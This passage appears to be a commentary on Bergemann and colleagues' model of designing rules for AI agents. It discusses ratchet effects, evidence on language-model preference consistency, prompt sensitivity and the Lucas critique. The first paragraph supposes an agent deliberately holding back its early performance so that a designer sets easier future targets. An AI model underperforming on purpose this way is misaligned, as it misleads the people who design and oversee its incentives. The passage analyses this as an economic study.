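In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an agent reports once and then acts. They point out that the designer can treat a long series of actions as a single choice, but there are so many possible series that the best rule is hard to find. A designer may also revise the rule after seeing what the agent does. An agent that expects this may hold back early on, like a factory manager who produces less this year to avoid a higher target next year.

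The model also assumes that an agent has consistent preferences. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that language models' choices become more consistent as the models grow, and they expect commercial pressure to continue this trend. But the language models in Cobben and colleagues' study played prisoner's dilemmas very differently when the game was presented with a story than when it wasn't. Bergemann and colleagues reply that their results can apply to an agent's preferences under a given prompt.

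This makes the theory consistent with the evidence but harder to use. A designer usually tells a language model about a new rule by changing its prompt, and the new wording may change the preferences the designer measured under the old prompt. Lucas's objection then applies to the agent's preferences as well as its habits.
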